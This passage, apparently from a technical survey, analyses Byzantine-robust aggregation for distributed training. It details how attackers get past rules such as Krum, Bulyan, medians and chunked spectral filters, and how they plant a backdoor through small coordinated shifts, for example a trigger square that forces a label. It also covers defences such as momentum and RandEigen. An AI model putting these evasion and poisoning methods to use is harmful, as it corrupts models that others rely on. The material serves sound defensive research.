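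Krum does no better. The squared distance between any two of these updates is 50, but each is only 25 from a vector of zeros, so if a Byzantine worker sends all zeros, Krum selects that vector.

If each of the 64 workers in the running example sent values for a random 1/64 of the parameters, each parameter would receive one nonzero value on average. A trimmed mean that drops the six largest and six smallest values would then return zero for more than 99.99% of parameters. Top-k choices overlap more than random ones because honest workers tend to have large values in the same places, but a median still changes a parameter only if at least half of the workers selected it.

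With error feedback, a worker subtracts what it has sent from its stored remainder, on the assumption that it will be applied to the model. If the median then discards the value, it is lost permanently, because it is in neither the model nor the worker's remainder.

Ignoring the zeros and taking the median of only the values sent creates a worse problem. Six Byzantine workers can agree to send values for the same 1/64 of the parameters, which is 1.09 billion parameters. Each of these would receive an average of 0.9 honest values, so the Byzantine workers would hold the majority for almost all of them.

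The general difficulty is that random selection makes identical gradients look very different. If a worker keeps k of d values and multiplies them by d/k, the expected squared error is

$$\Big(\frac dk-1\Big)\|g\|^2 .$$

For d/k = 64 this is 63 times the squared length of the gradient. A robust rule allows an error proportional to the spread of the honest updates. At f = 6, even the best possible κ of 0.12 permits a squared error about seven times ‖g‖², so the guarantee no longer ensures a step in a useful direction.

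### A shared random mask

Gupta and colleagues solve this by having all the workers send the same randomly chosen coordinates on each step. In the five-worker example, if everyone sends the third value, the rule receives five copies of [0, 0, 5, 0, 0], and their median is the same vector. The step is still noisy because it changes only one parameter, but the noise is identical for every honest worker, so it doesn't hide an outlier.

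Their method, RoSDHB, removes much of the remaining noise with momentum. A server stores a running average for each worker,

$$m_i\leftarrow\beta\,m_i+(1-\beta)\,\tilde g_i ,$$

where $\tilde g_i$ is the worker's masked and rescaled gradient, and applies the robust rule to these averages instead of the latest gradients. Over many steps, each mᵢ collects information about every parameter.

Workers send only the coordinates in the mask, so an attacker can't hide changes outside it, as it could when workers sampled coordinates only to estimate distances.

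A shared mask also saves space because all the workers can generate it from the same random seed, so they don't have to send positions. At Covenant's rate of one value in 64, each worker in the running example would send 2.19 GB with full 16-bit values, slightly more than the 1.91 GB that Covenant's method needs for 2-bit values with positions. The disadvantage is that a random mask selects values regardless of their size.

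With a coordinate-wise rule, the messages that return the results can be small too. For a parameter outside the mask, every worker's average is multiplied by the same factor β, so the median or trimmed mean is also multiplied by β. Workers that store the previous result can calculate the new one themselves, so the shard owners need to send only the results for parameters inside the mask.

The memory requirement doesn't shrink. Gupta and colleagues put it at 2(n + 1)d numbers for the server, which take up 36.4 TB at 32 bits each in the running example. Spreading them over all 2,048 GPUs adds 17.8 GB to the 39 GB of training state on each GPU.

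The tests of RoSDHB used a trimmed mean, 10 honest workers and up to nine attackers, with the attack from *A Little Is Enough* and one other. They compared it with Byz-DASHA-PAGE, an earlier method from *Communication Compression for Byzantine Robust Learning* (Rammal, Gruntkowska and colleagues, 2024). On CIFAR-10, RoSDHB reached more than 70% accuracy, compared with about 44% for Byz-DASHA-PAGE. On handwritten digits, when workers sent at most a tenth of their values, RoSDHB reached 92.5% and Byz-DASHA-PAGE reached 88.5%.

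The models had 11 million and 12,000 parameters respectively, and the strongest compression kept 5% of the values, about three times the share that Covenant kept. The proof is also further from practice than the experiments. It assumes that workers compute exact gradients over all their data, and its step size is at most

$$\frac{1}{23{,}200\,L}\cdot\frac kd ,$$

where L bounds how fast the gradient changes. One term in the error bound grows in proportion to d/k, so keeping one value in 64 could require 64 times as many steps to reduce that term to the same level. Gupta and colleagues leave the case of several local steps per exchange, which is how Covenant trained, to future work.

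### Keeping a full copy for each worker

Top-k can work with a robust rule if the server applies the rule to full-sized gradient estimates rather than to the sparse messages. The server keeps an estimate gᵢ of each worker's gradient, and the worker keeps an identical copy. The worker sends only the compressed difference between its current gradient and that copy, and both sides add it to gᵢ. Most values in the resulting estimates are no longer zero.

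Rammal and colleagues introduced the first robust method of this kind, Byz-EF21. It requires exact gradients over all of a worker's data, which is unrealistic for a language model trained on most of its text only once. Byz-VR-MARINA, which Gorbunov and colleagues proposed in 2022, and Byz-DASHA-PAGE can use small batches on most steps but still occasionally compute an exact gradient. Byz-VR-MARINA also sends that gradient uncompressed.

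*Accelerating Byzantine-Robust Distributed Learning with Compressed Communication* (Li, Liu and Yi, 2026) introduces Byz-DM21, a method that does not need exact gradients. Each worker smooths its gradients with momentum twice before compressing the change. The paper proves that, with slow smoothing, this roughly halves the noise variance compared with smoothing once.

The analysis also gives Byz-DM21 a smaller remaining error than Byz-EF21 when honest workers have different data. If ζ² measures how much their data differ, the remaining error is proportional to κζ² for Byz-DM21 and to at least (κ + √κ)ζ² for Byz-EF21. At κ = 0.12, the second expression is about four times as large as the first.

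These methods reduce traffic but need more memory, which suits Covenant's design badly. Each Covenant worker downloaded every selected update, so to apply the rule itself it would have to store a full estimate for each of 20 contributors. In 32-bit numbers, those estimates would take 5.8 TB, nearly four times the memory of the eight B200 GPUs that the run expected each participant to have. Byz-DM21 also starts with an uncompressed gradient from every worker, so a run with changing participants would need another 288 GB gradient, in 32-bit numbers, each time somebody joined. Dividing the estimates among 20 shard owners would reduce the memory to 288 GB each, but workers would then have to trust the owners' results or check them as BTARD does.

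## Why small changes across billions of parameters pass unnoticed

Robustness conditions such as the one by Allouah and colleagues allow an error proportional to the spread of the honest updates. In a model with billions of parameters, small random differences in every parameter add up to a very large spread. Attackers can hide a harmful change within that spread.

### How far apart honest updates lie

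Suppose honest updates vary around their mean μ with standard deviation σ in each parameter. The squared distance of an update from the mean is then a sum of d terms that average σ², so

$$\|x_i-\mu\|\approx\sigma\sqrt d .$$

For 70 billion parameters, √d is about 265,000, so every honest update lies about 265,000σ from the mean, even though hardly any of its individual values look unusual.

Now let an attacker send b, which differs from the mean by zσ in every parameter. With z = 0.5, each value of b is closer to the mean than about 62% of honest values would be. The whole shift still has length zσ√d, or 132,000σ. The typical distances are

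$$\|x_i-x_j\|\approx\sqrt2\,\sigma\sqrt d,\qquad \|x_i-b\|\approx\sqrt{1+z^2}\,\sigma\sqrt d .$$

The distance between two honest updates includes random noise from both. The vector b contains only the shift and no noise, so for any z below 1 it is closer to each honest update than the honest updates are to one another. If the noise were independent across parameters, the distances between honest updates would differ from the formula by only a few parts per million, and an honest update would almost never rank ahead of b by chance. Real gradient noise is correlated, which makes the distances vary more but does not change their averages.

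Krum selects the update closest to its neighbours, so it selects b. Six attackers who send identical copies do slightly better than one, because the distance between copies is zero. In the running example, a copy scores 51(1 + z²)σ²d, while an honest update scores 112σ²d if z is above 1. Krum therefore selects a copy for any z up to 1.09.

The other rules pass on only part of the shift. The table assumes normally distributed noise and six attackers out of 64, all sending b with z just below 1.

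| Rule | Shift of the output in each parameter | Length of the whole shift |
|---|---|---|
| Krum | 1.00σ | 265,000σ |
| Bulyan | 0.24σ | 63,000σ |
| Coordinate-wise median | 0.13σ | 35,000σ |
| Trimmed mean | 0.12σ | 31,000σ |
| Geometric median | 0.10σ | 27,000σ |
| Multi-Krum, m = 58 | 0.10σ | 27,000σ |
| Mean | 0.09σ | 25,000σ |

The mean moves least because it includes all the honest values, which dilute the attack. This does not justify using it, since an attacker does not need to keep z small against a plain mean.

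A shift of 0.13σ is also no larger than the ordinary noise in an average of 58 honest updates, but it accumulates faster if its direction stays constant. Independent noise partly cancels from one step to the next, so its total grows with the square root of the number of steps, while the total shift grows in proportion to the number of steps. After 100 steps at a fixed step size, the accumulated shift is ten times the accumulated noise.

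If the noise is independent across parameters, honest updates vary by only about σ along the direction of the shift, while the attackers' updates are shifted by zσ√d. Anyone who knew that direction could easily spot the attackers, and the strong rules in the next section search for it.

### A large change hidden in one parameter

Krum's score depends on the length of a deviation and not on how the deviation is distributed. An attacker can therefore put all of it into a single parameter, as *The Hidden Vulnerability of Distributed Learning in Byzantium* showed in 2018. If b equals the honest mean except for a change of λ in one parameter, its squared distance from an honest update is about

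$$\sigma^2 d+\lambda^2 ,$$

which is below the honest 2σ²d whenever λ < σ√d. In the running example, one value can be wrong by 265,000 times its normal spread, and Krum will still prefer that update. Six identical copies raise the limit to about 289,000. A proof that training converges gives little protection here, because training can converge to a useless model.

Bulyan's second stage removes such values. With f = 6, at least 46 of the 52 updates that reach it are honest, so a value 265,000σ away can't be among the 40 nearest to the median. The paper shows that the remaining error in each parameter is at most on the order of the updates' spread divided by √d. If the spread is measured over the whole vector, where it is σ√d, the error per parameter is at most on the order of σ.

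This tightly limits the error in any one parameter. However, an error of order σ in all 70 billion parameters still has a length of order σ√d, so Bulyan stops the concentrated attack while still allowing one that is spread out.

### A small change in every parameter

*A Little Is Enough* exploited that leeway a year later. Its attackers all send the same value for a parameter and try to make that value the median. With 50 workers, 24 of them corrupted, a majority is 26, so the attackers need two honest workers whose values are even higher. Two out of 50 is 4%, and in a normal distribution 4% of values lie more than 1.75 standard deviations above the mean, so all 24 attackers send the value at that point.

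However, the two outlying workers must come from the 26 honest ones, not from all 50. *SoK* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of attacks and defences, gives a version of the formula that divides by the number of honest workers, which lowers z to about 1.43. The original experiments kept z at or below 1.5 to allow for errors in estimating μ and σ.

With only six attackers among 64 workers, the original formula gives z = 0.20 and the later one gives 0.09. An attacker's value can be the median only if it is close to the middle. The six attackers can still move the median by 0.13σ with values further out, because each value they place on one side pushes the median towards that side.

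The experiments trained an image classifier with about a million parameters on CIFAR-10. It reached 59.6% accuracy without an attack. Shifting every worker's parameters by half a standard deviation reduced accuracy to 28.4%, so training was very sensitive to small changes in a constant direction. The next test corrupted only 20% of the workers, with z = 1. The accuracies below are calculated from the relative losses the paper reports.

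| Rule | Relative loss of accuracy | Approximate accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 28% | 43% |
| Mean of the values nearest the median | 45% | 33% |
| Bulyan | 52% | 29% |
| Krum | 66% | 20% |

The plain mean performed best and Krum worst, as the geometry predicts. Krum lost a third of its accuracy even when only 5% of workers were corrupted. Bulyan did worse than its second stage alone because its first stage discards honest updates while keeping the attackers' updates. With 12 attackers among 51 workers, the first stage keeps 27 updates, which can include all 12 from the attackers.

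These results are from 2019 and a weak classifier, so the size of the losses is weak evidence about a modern language model. The order of the rules is better evidence because it follows from how each rule treats the shift.

The same room can hold a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only for inputs the attacker has chosen. Let h be the gradient of the loss on the backdoor task. A shift of zσ in every parameter, with the signs chosen to help the backdoor, lowers that loss in one step by up to about

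$$\gamma\,z\,\sigma\sum_{k=1}^{d}|h_k| ,$$

if the rule passes on the whole shift. Each term can be tiny, but there are d of them. The attackers in *A Little Is Enough* trained a model on the backdoor while penalising any change larger than the allowed range, and then cut off whatever still exceeded it.

In one test, 12 of 51 workers, using z = 0.2, trained the CIFAR-10 model to assign a fixed label to any image with a bright five-by-five square in one corner.

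| Rule | Accuracy on normal images | Images with the square that got the attackers' label |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 59.1% | 7.3% |
| Mean of the values nearest the median | 55.6% | 80.7% |
| Krum | 52.5% | 95.1% |
| Bulyan | 51.9% | 84.3% |

An operator who did not know what accuracy to expect could easily overlook a loss of four to eight percentage points. Taking the mean protected the model because 39 honest workers diluted the change, but this protection failed in a test on handwritten digits with a larger shift. The backdoor succeeded every time, and the model still classified 95.6% of normal images correctly.

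### Turning the step around

The rule's output F reduces the loss as long as it points roughly the same way as the true gradient g, meaning that their inner product is positive. Xie, Koyejo and Gupta (2019) observed in *Fall of Empires* that limiting the distance between F and g doesn't guarantee a positive inner product when g is short. In their attack, inner-product manipulation, every Byzantine worker sends the mean of the honest gradients multiplied by a negative number −a.

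The median can fail even with a single parameter. Three honest workers send −0.1, 0.1 and 0.3, which average 0.1, and two attackers send −4 and −2. The median of all five values is −0.1, which has the wrong sign. Krum can fail too. Six honest workers send 0, 0.02, 0.14, 0.26, 0.38 and 0.5, and three attackers all send −0.1. Each attacker's value scores 0.0244 and the lowest honest score is 0.0304, so Krum returns −0.1.

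The two rules need opposite values of a. The vector −ag lies (1 + a)‖g‖ from the honest mean, so by the earlier geometry a single attacker gets past Krum when

$$(1+a)\,\|g\|<\sigma\sqrt d .$$

This condition is easiest to meet when a is small. It also becomes easier to meet as training converges, because g shrinks while the noise remains. Against the median, the attackers are most effective when they send large values, all with the opposite sign to the true gradient. This reverses the sign of the aggregated gradient for every parameter whose true gradient is smaller than the shift they cause, which is 0.13σ in the running example.

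Xie and colleagues tested both attacks on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers. With 12 Byzantine workers, the median failed at a = 0.1 and a = 10, and training stalled even when the attackers sent zeros. With 11, Krum failed for values of a up to 1 but withstood a = 10. That is why Krum had passed its original test, in which the attackers sent the opposite of the gradient at a very large scale. The median's earlier test used wrong labels, which probably produced bad values on both sides of the honest ones, so they largely cancelled out.

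Nearly half the workers were Byzantine in these tests. The underlying weakness also exists at f = 6. The best κ that any rule could have is then 0.12, which permits a bias of

$$\sqrt{0.115}\;\sigma\sqrt d\approx 90{,}000\,\sigma .$$

If the true gradient is shorter than that, a rule can satisfy its guarantee and still increase the loss. A bound on the bias stops a few workers from destroying the model in a single step, but it doesn't stop them from choosing the direction of the error, repeating it on every step or using it to plant a backdoor. Larger batches reduce the problem, since quadrupling the tokens per worker halves σ, but they don't change how the bias depends on d.

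### What the attackers have to know

In the strongest version of these attacks, the attackers are assumed to see every honest update before sending their own, and many evaluations include this assumption. Gupta and colleagues let the attackers observe all messages between the server and the honest workers, and Li and colleagues, who proposed Byz-DM21, assume that the attackers know every client's data.

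*A Little Is Enough* requires only the gradients of the corrupted workers to estimate μ and σ, provided all workers draw from the same data. With six corrupted workers, the estimated mean is off by about σ/√6 = 0.41σ in each parameter, twice the shift of 0.20σ that the formula allows. The estimate is still good enough to get past Krum, because the malicious gradient's squared distance to those of the other 58 workers is (1 + 1/6 + z²)σ²d. For any z up to 0.91, this is less than 2σ²d, the squared distance between two honest gradients.

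The attackers must first combine their gradients, which requires an extra all-reduce. Gorbunov and colleagues left this attack and inner-product manipulation out of BTARD's language-model test because of that extra step.

In the running example, each of the six attackers would send 233 GB to compute their mean and another 233 GB to compute the spread. This takes about three and a half hours per step over home connections of 300 Mb/s, but 0.3 seconds at the 1.6 TB/s assumed for a data-centre worker. The extra all-reduce is therefore an obstacle for volunteers on the internet, but a much smaller one for several compromised workers in one cluster.

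Some versions of the attack need no communication between attackers during training. To shift a coordinate-wise median, attackers only have to agree in advance on a direction for each parameter, for instance from a shared random seed, and send values beyond the honest range in that direction. These updates would have unusually large norms, so a norm check would catch them. Attackers could avoid this by each adding a small agreed shift to their own honest gradient. Their updates would then be slightly farther than usual from the honest ones, and Krum would no longer be especially likely to select them.

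### What evaluations in 2025 and 2026 found

The two attacks from 2019 are now routine tests. *Byzantine-Robust Optimization under (L_0, L_1)-Smoothness* (2026) uses the first, with z = 1, on problems that include handwritten digits and a character-level language model. *Theoretical Foundations of Communication-Efficient, Robust, and Practical Distributed and Federated Optimization* (2026) still cites both attacks as the reason that replacing the mean with a robust rule is not enough.

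Researchers have tested many defences under easier conditions. *Decoding FL Defenses* (Khan, Shejwalkar and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 50 papers on defences for federated learning, in which participants train on private data. About 30% used only the MNIST handwritten digits, which Khan and colleagues call intrinsically robust, and 40% used simplistic attacks. The results from 2019 support their view of MNIST. Shifting every worker's parameters by 1.5σ left the digit classifier with 77.8% accuracy but reduced the CIFAR-10 model's accuracy to 17.5%.

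*SpectralKrum* (Tripathi, Sharma and colleagues, 2025) compared nine rules on CIFAR-10 with very unequal data, ten clients per round and two attackers. In one attack, the attackers sent μ − cσ for a constant c. In another, called adaptive steering, they estimated the directions in which past aggregates had varied and kept most of the malicious change within them. The table gives the accuracy for six of the rules, averaged over all training rounds.

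| Rule | No attack | μ − cσ | Adaptive steering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Krum | 26.8% | 26.4% | 26.4% |
| Bulyan | 39.0% | 41.5% | 40.8% |
| Coordinate-wise median | 48.0% | 45.4% | 35.7% |
| Multi-Krum | 51.7% | 50.8% | 51.0% |
| Trimmed mean | 55.2% | 51.8% | 45.2% |
| Geometric median | 57.8% | 56.4% | 39.6% |

The uniform shift lowered accuracy by at most 3.4 percentage points, far less than in 2019. This is only weak evidence that the problem has become smaller, because the model had about 10,000 parameters, so √d was around 100 instead of 265,000, and Krum was already so inaccurate without an attack that it had little accuracy left to lose. Bulyan's condition would also have required 11 clients. Adaptive steering did much more harm to the geometric median and the coordinate-wise rules, which suggests that the direction of a hidden change can matter more than its size.

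Tripathi and colleagues also conclude that no defence based only on aggregation can fully neutralise a well-made backdoor. But in their table they report overall accuracy, not how often the backdoor worked.

No one has tested these attacks on full updates at anything near 70 billion parameters, and Li and colleagues exchanged only low-rank updates in their language-model tests.

### Averaging each worker's updates over time

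The main reply to these attacks uses the fact that honest noise changes from step to step while a harmful shift has to persist. Karimireddy and colleagues prove that some memory of this kind is necessary. Their theorem covers every method whose output stays the same if the updates are shuffled among the workers on each step, which includes the median, the trimmed mean, the geometric median, Krum and Bulyan. For any such method there is a simple convex problem on which the final loss exceeds the optimum by at least the order of

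$$\frac{\varepsilon\,\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}{c},$$

however long training continues. Here c measures the curvature of the loss, and σ²_total is the variance of the whole update, or σ²d in the notation above. The form is what one would expect from a steady bias. Training settles where the true gradient cancels the bias, and on a flatter loss that point is further from the optimum.

The theorem requires at least 4(1 + log t) Byzantine workers after t steps. For 10,000 steps that is 41, so the theorem doesn't strictly apply to a run with 6 attackers out of 64 workers. But Karimireddy and colleagues observed the same failure in experiments with 5 attackers out of 25.

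Their remedy, which RoSDHB also uses, is to apply the robust rule to each worker's momentum instead of its latest gradient. The factor β sets how slowly old gradients fade. If the noise is independent between steps, momentum multiplies its variance by (1 − β)/(1 + β), while a constant shift keeps its full size and so stands out more.

| β | Steps averaged, roughly | Honest spread per parameter | Longest shift that Krum prefers, one attacker |
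|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | σ | 265,000σ |
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.23σ | 61,000σ |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.07σ | 19,000σ |

The attackers can respond by making their shift smaller, so for any fixed β some room remains. The proof closes it by moving β towards 1 and reducing the step size as the planned run gets longer. Old gradients then have more weight, which is safe only if the parameters change slowly. Leaving out constants, the average squared gradient after T steps is of order

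$$\sqrt{\frac{\sigma_{\text{total}}^2}{T}\Big(\frac1n+\varepsilon\Big)} .$$

If six of 64 workers are attackers, the bracketed term is seven times as large as it would be with no attackers, so reaching the same accuracy could take seven times as many steps.

In tests on CIFAR-10 with 25 workers and 32 images per worker, momentum generally helped every rule, most of all against the two attacks from 2019. Centred clipping with momentum came very close to training without attackers. The method depends on the set of Byzantine workers staying the same throughout training. If an attacker can take over a different set at each step, a worker's history no longer shows whether it is Byzantine, and the lower bound applies to every method. Xie and colleagues allowed this in their tests, replacing a random subset of gradients at each step. Karimireddy and colleagues also leave backdoors as an open problem,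 particularly when workers have different data.

Each worker stores 280 GB of 32-bit momentum, or 17.9 TB across the cluster. This adds 22% to each worker's training state unless it replaces the optimiser's own momentum. Workers can't save space by merging their histories, because averaging all the momentum vectors gives the ordinary shared momentum, in which nobody can tell the workers apart.

Shard owners could store the histories instead, but each would then have to store 64 versions of its shard in 32-bit numbers, which also takes 280 GB. A replacement worker starts with no history, and with β = 0.99 its momentum takes on the order of 100 steps to become as steady as the others'. Until then, a distance-based rule may reject it for being new.

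## Rules with stronger guarantees, and whether they are affordable

A small shift in every parameter gets past rules that check individual values or distances, but it is easy to detect when the updates are projected onto the direction of the shift. Spectral filtering rules search for such a direction and remove the updates furthest out along it.

### How a spectral filter works

Write μ for the mean of the updates and v for a vector of length 1. The variance of the updates along v is

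$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}\langle v,\,x_i-\mu\rangle^2 .$$

A filter repeats four steps:

1. Compute the mean μ.
2. Find the direction v with the largest variance.
3. Measure each update's distance from the mean along v.
4. Remove the update that is furthest out, or reduce the weight of every update according to its distance.

It stops when the largest variance is small enough, and returns the mean of the remaining updates.

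This works because attackers can't move the mean far without increasing the variance. If a fraction ε of the updates lies at distance D from the honest mean, all on the same side, they shift the overall mean by εD and add ε(1 − ε)D² to the variance in that direction. If the filter allows a variance of at most Λ, the shift is at most

$$\sqrt{\frac{\varepsilon}{1-\varepsilon}}\,\sqrt{\Lambda}.$$

For six attackers out of 64, that is 0.32√Λ. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, though it can still affect Λ.

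Suppose five workers send updates with two parameters, and worker 5 is Byzantine. The updates vary most along the diagonal, the direction in which both parameters increase together.

| | Update | Distance from the mean along the diagonal |
|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | [3, 0] | 1.27 |
| Worker 2 | [−3, 0] | −2.97 |
| Worker 3 | [0, 3] | 1.27 |
| Worker 4 | [0, −3] | −2.97 |
| Worker 5 (Byzantine) | [3, 3] | 3.39 |

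The honest mean is [0, 0]. Neither of worker 5's values is unusual, since for each parameter an honest worker also sent a 3. A trimmed mean that drops the largest and smallest value for each parameter returns [1, 1], which is worse than the plain mean of [0.6, 0.6]. The coordinate-wise median returns [0, 0] here, but only because two honest values for each parameter are exactly 0. The filter finds a variance of 6.48 along the diagonal, compared with 5.04 along either axis. It removes worker 5 and returns [0, 0].

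Worker 5 stands out only slightly because equal deviations in two parameters combine into one that is √2 times as long. With d parameters, the factor is √d.

### Weak and strong bounds

Let λ be the largest variance of the honest updates in any direction. *Attacking Byzantine Robust Aggregation in High Dimensions*, by Choudhary, Kolluri and Saxena, divides robust rules into two classes by their worst-case bias:

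$$\text{weak: } O\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon d}\big)\sqrt{\lambda},\qquad\qquad \text{strong: } O\big(\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)\sqrt{\lambda}.$$

The median, the trimmed mean and the geometric median have weak guarantees because small errors can accumulate over all d coordinates. Rules with stronger guarantees prevent this by limiting the error in every direction at once.

The original filter has to know roughly how much honest updates vary. It stops when the largest variance falls below a threshold, which implementations set at between √20 (about 4.5) and 9 times an estimate of λ. Allouah, Guerraoui and Stephan (2025), in *Towards Trustworthy Federated Learning with Untrusted Participants*, remove this requirement. Their rule, CAF (Covariance-bound Agnostic Filter), needs only an upper limit on f. It keeps reducing weights until they add up to less than n − 2f, then returns the weighted mean from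 the round in which the largest variance was smallest. For any set S of n − f workers who might be the honest ones, with mean $\bar x_S$ and largest variance λ_S, they prove

$$\|F-\bar x_S\|^2\le\kappa\,\lambda_S,\qquad \kappa=\frac{6f}{n-f}\Big(1+\frac{f}{n-2f}\Big)^2 .$$

In the running example with f = 6, κ is 0.77. The condition has the same form as the one in *Fixing by Mixing*, but uses the largest variance in any single direction instead of the sum of the variances in all directions.

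Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023) introduced this stricter criterion in *On the Privacy-Robustness-Utility Trilemma in Distributed Learning*. They also proposed a simpler strong rule, SMEA (Smallest Maximum Eigenvalue Averaging), which examines every subset of n − f updates and averages the subset whose largest variance along any direction is smallest. Its κ is 0.51 in the running example.

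| Strong rule | Published cost |
|---|---|
| Tukey median | NP-hard in d |
| Sum of squares | polynomial, but impractical above about 10 parameters |
| No-regret | (n + d³)d |
| Filtering | εnd³ |
| SMEA | d³ for each possible subset |
| CAF | f(nd² + d³), or fnd log d with an approximate search |

### A table with 70 billion rows

The d³ in these operation counts comes from the covariance matrix, a d by d table of how every parameter varies with every other. The direction of largest variance is the matrix's top eigenvector. For 70 billion parameters, the matrix has 4.9 × 10²¹ entries and would take up about 10 zettabytes in 16-bit numbers. Computing the top eigenvector exactly would take on the order of 3 × 10³² operations, or 13 million years on the running example's 2,048 GPUs.

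This method is too slow to run on whole updates, even for small models. Choudhary and colleagues estimate that finding the top eigenvector takes about 150 seconds on one processor core for 10,000 parameters. Implementations therefore cut each update into chunks, typically of 1,000 parameters, filter each chunk separately and join the results. Larger chunks make aggregation much slower. In tests by De Zhang Lee and colleagues, who proposed a faster filter in *A Practical and Secure Byzantine Robust Aggregator*, aggregation took 35 seconds per training step with chunks of 1,000 parameters and 263 seconds with chunks of 5,000.

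Splitting the running example into chunks of 1,000 parameters would give 70 million chunks. Lee and colleagues put the computation at ndC² operations, where C is the number of parameters per chunk. That is about 4.5 × 10¹⁸ operations here, more than twice the arithmetic of the training step itself.

### HIDRA: a near-maximal error in every chunk

Chunking also weakens the guarantee, which Choudhary and colleagues exploit with an attack called HIDRA. Within each chunk, all the attackers send the same vector, shifted from the honest mean in the direction that pulls the aggregate towards zero. They size the shift to keep the largest variance just below the filter's threshold, so the filter removes nothing.

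With 20% attackers and a threshold of √20 times λ, the variance formula above allows a shift of about 0.93√λ in each chunk. If the chunks have similar noise, the shifts in c chunks combine into a vector √c times as long:

$$0.93\,\sqrt{\lambda}\times\sqrt{c},\qquad c=\frac{d}{1000}.$$

The total grows with √d, as it does for a weak rule. In experiments, the measured bias closely followed the predicted bias as the number of dimensions increased.

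The experiments used 100 workers and image classifiers with 320,000 to 1.7 million parameters. With 20% of the workers attacking, HIDRA reduced accuracy under chunked filtering from 94% to 7% on handwritten digits, by 70 percentage points on pictures of clothing, and by 62 points on CIFAR-10. The earlier attacks that Choudhary and colleagues tried reduced accuracy by less than 5 points. HIDRA also worked when the attackers saw only their own gradients, though accuracy on CIFAR-10 then fell by 26 points.

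The filter made the attack easier by using one constant threshold for every chunk, based on the largest variance in any chunk. This let attackers deviate further in low-variance chunks than the honest noise there would justify. A defence designed for this attack could also detect it by looking for its identical vectors.

Choudhary and colleagues argue that the computational bottleneck is fundamental to strong aggregation. Their proof starts from honest updates with equal variance in every direction and adds attackers along two perpendicular directions, at distances that make their lengths look normal. A strong rule must largely ignore these attackers but the plain mean does not, so the difference between the two outputs points towards the attackers. The direction of largest variance can then be calculated from the attackers' positions with little extra work. A fast strong rule would therefore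 give a fast way to find that direction, at least for inputs of this kind.

The proof links the two problems but doesn't show that either is slow to solve. Choudhary and colleagues' evidence for slowness is that the best algorithms they know of take d³ operations for an exact answer. They also cite two earlier strong rules with running times close to linear in d. One takes on the order of nd/ε⁶ operations and requires a kind of solver they consider unavailable for large d. At ε = 6/64, the factor 1/ε⁶ alone is about 1.5 million.

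### RandEigen: a faster search

Lee and colleagues answered HIDRA in 2025 with RandEigen, which filters whole updates instead of chunks.

1. It projects every update onto k random directions, where k is about 100 times the natural logarithm of d.
2. It finds the direction of largest variance among these short vectors by power iteration, which repeatedly multiplies a starting vector by the covariance matrix until its direction settles.
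3. It removes each update with a probability proportional to its distance from the mean along that direction, so the furthest one always goes.
4. It stops when the largest variance no longer changes, when fewer than (1 − 5ε)n updates remain, or after 2εn rounds.

RandEigen returns the mean of the original, full-length updates that remain after filtering. Its running time is close to nd, apart from logarithmic factors, and it needs no threshold. It was about 15 times as fast as ordinary filtering for 1,000 parameters and more than 300 times as fast for about 9,000.

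| Accuracy under HIDRA, 20% attackers | Chunked filtering | RandEigen |
|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 9.8% | 93.4% |
| Pictures of clothing | 10.1% | 76.8% |
| Sentiment of sentences (BERT) | 43.7% | 92.7% |

Without an attack, RandEigen reduced accuracy by at most 2 percentage points. These results show that it withstands an attack tuned to another rule's threshold. Lee and colleagues themselves describe HIDRA as overfitted to sharp thresholds, and an update designed specifically for RandEigen might be more effective.

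The largest model tested was BERT, a language model with about 134 million parameters, roughly 1/500 as many as in the running example. The BERT timings probably don't cover the whole update. The BERT test had about 100 times as much data to aggregate as the image tests, yet RandEigen took 1.6 to 1.8 seconds per step on BERT and 2.1 to 2.8 seconds on the image models. Chunked filtering also took about the same time on both.

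The proof requires at most one attacker in 12, which allows five out of 64 but not six. It also requires the honest updates to be stable, meaning that leaving some of them out doesn't change their mean or variance too much. This is easy to satisfy, because the permitted change is itself measured against λ. The constant in the bound is a bigger problem:

$$\text{bias}\le\sqrt{20}\,\Big(\frac2\varepsilon+2\Big)\sqrt{\lambda}.$$

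For f = 5 this is 123√λ, compared with 0.78√λ for CAF. It also grows as the number of attackers falls, which suggests a loose analysis rather than a bad rule.

In *Watermark Robustness and Radioactivity May Be at Odds in Federated Learning*, Huang, Shao and Baluta (2025) used RandEigen while fine-tuning small language models with 30 simulated clients. Even though they filtered one layer at a time, they had to split large layers, such as the embedding layers of a model with 70 million parameters, into 8 or 16 parts to fit in the memory of an 80 GB GPU.

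The random projection is the likely cause. An embedding layer in that model has about 26 million parameters, so a projection matrix with the standard settings would have about 1,700 entries per parameter, or 175 GB in 32-bit numbers. Lee and colleagues report a memory overhead of at most 0.05 GB, which is too little to include the whole matrix even for their image models. For 70 billion parameters, the matrix would take up about 700 TB, though a program could generate it in pieces and discard each one after use.

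Huang and colleagues studied whether a server could remove the influence of clients whose training text carried a watermark, a hidden statistical signal. RandEigen removed almost all of these clients when the others trained on natural text. In one control test, the watermark was switched off and all clients used machine-generated text, so there were no real outliers. RandEigen still removed about 40% of the clients designated to carry the watermark, and 93% of the clients it removed were ordinary ones, roughly what random selection would produce with two designated clients out of 30. Without a threshold, the filter can thus discard many honest updates even when there are no outliers. In the running example with f = 6, it could remove 30 of the 64 workers before reaching its removal limit. The effect on training seems small, since the final loss in the main tests rose by at most 0.34%.

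### Finding the direction from a 64 by 64 table

With only 64 workers, the filter can get everything it needs from the inner products between updates, without chunks or random projections. The updates differ from their mean in at most 63 independent directions, however many parameters they have.

Let A be a table whose rows are the vectors $(x_i-\mu)/\sqrt n$. The covariance matrix is AᵀA, with d rows and d columns. The product AAᵀ has only n rows and n columns, and the two share the same nonzero eigenvalues. If u is the top eigenvector of the small table, with length 1 and eigenvalue Λ, then

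$$v=\frac{A^{\mathsf T}u}{\sqrt\Lambda},\qquad \langle v,\,x_i-\mu\rangle=\sqrt{n\Lambda}\;u_i .$$

The second equation gives each worker's distance along v directly from u, so the filter never has to compute v, a vector with 70 billion entries.

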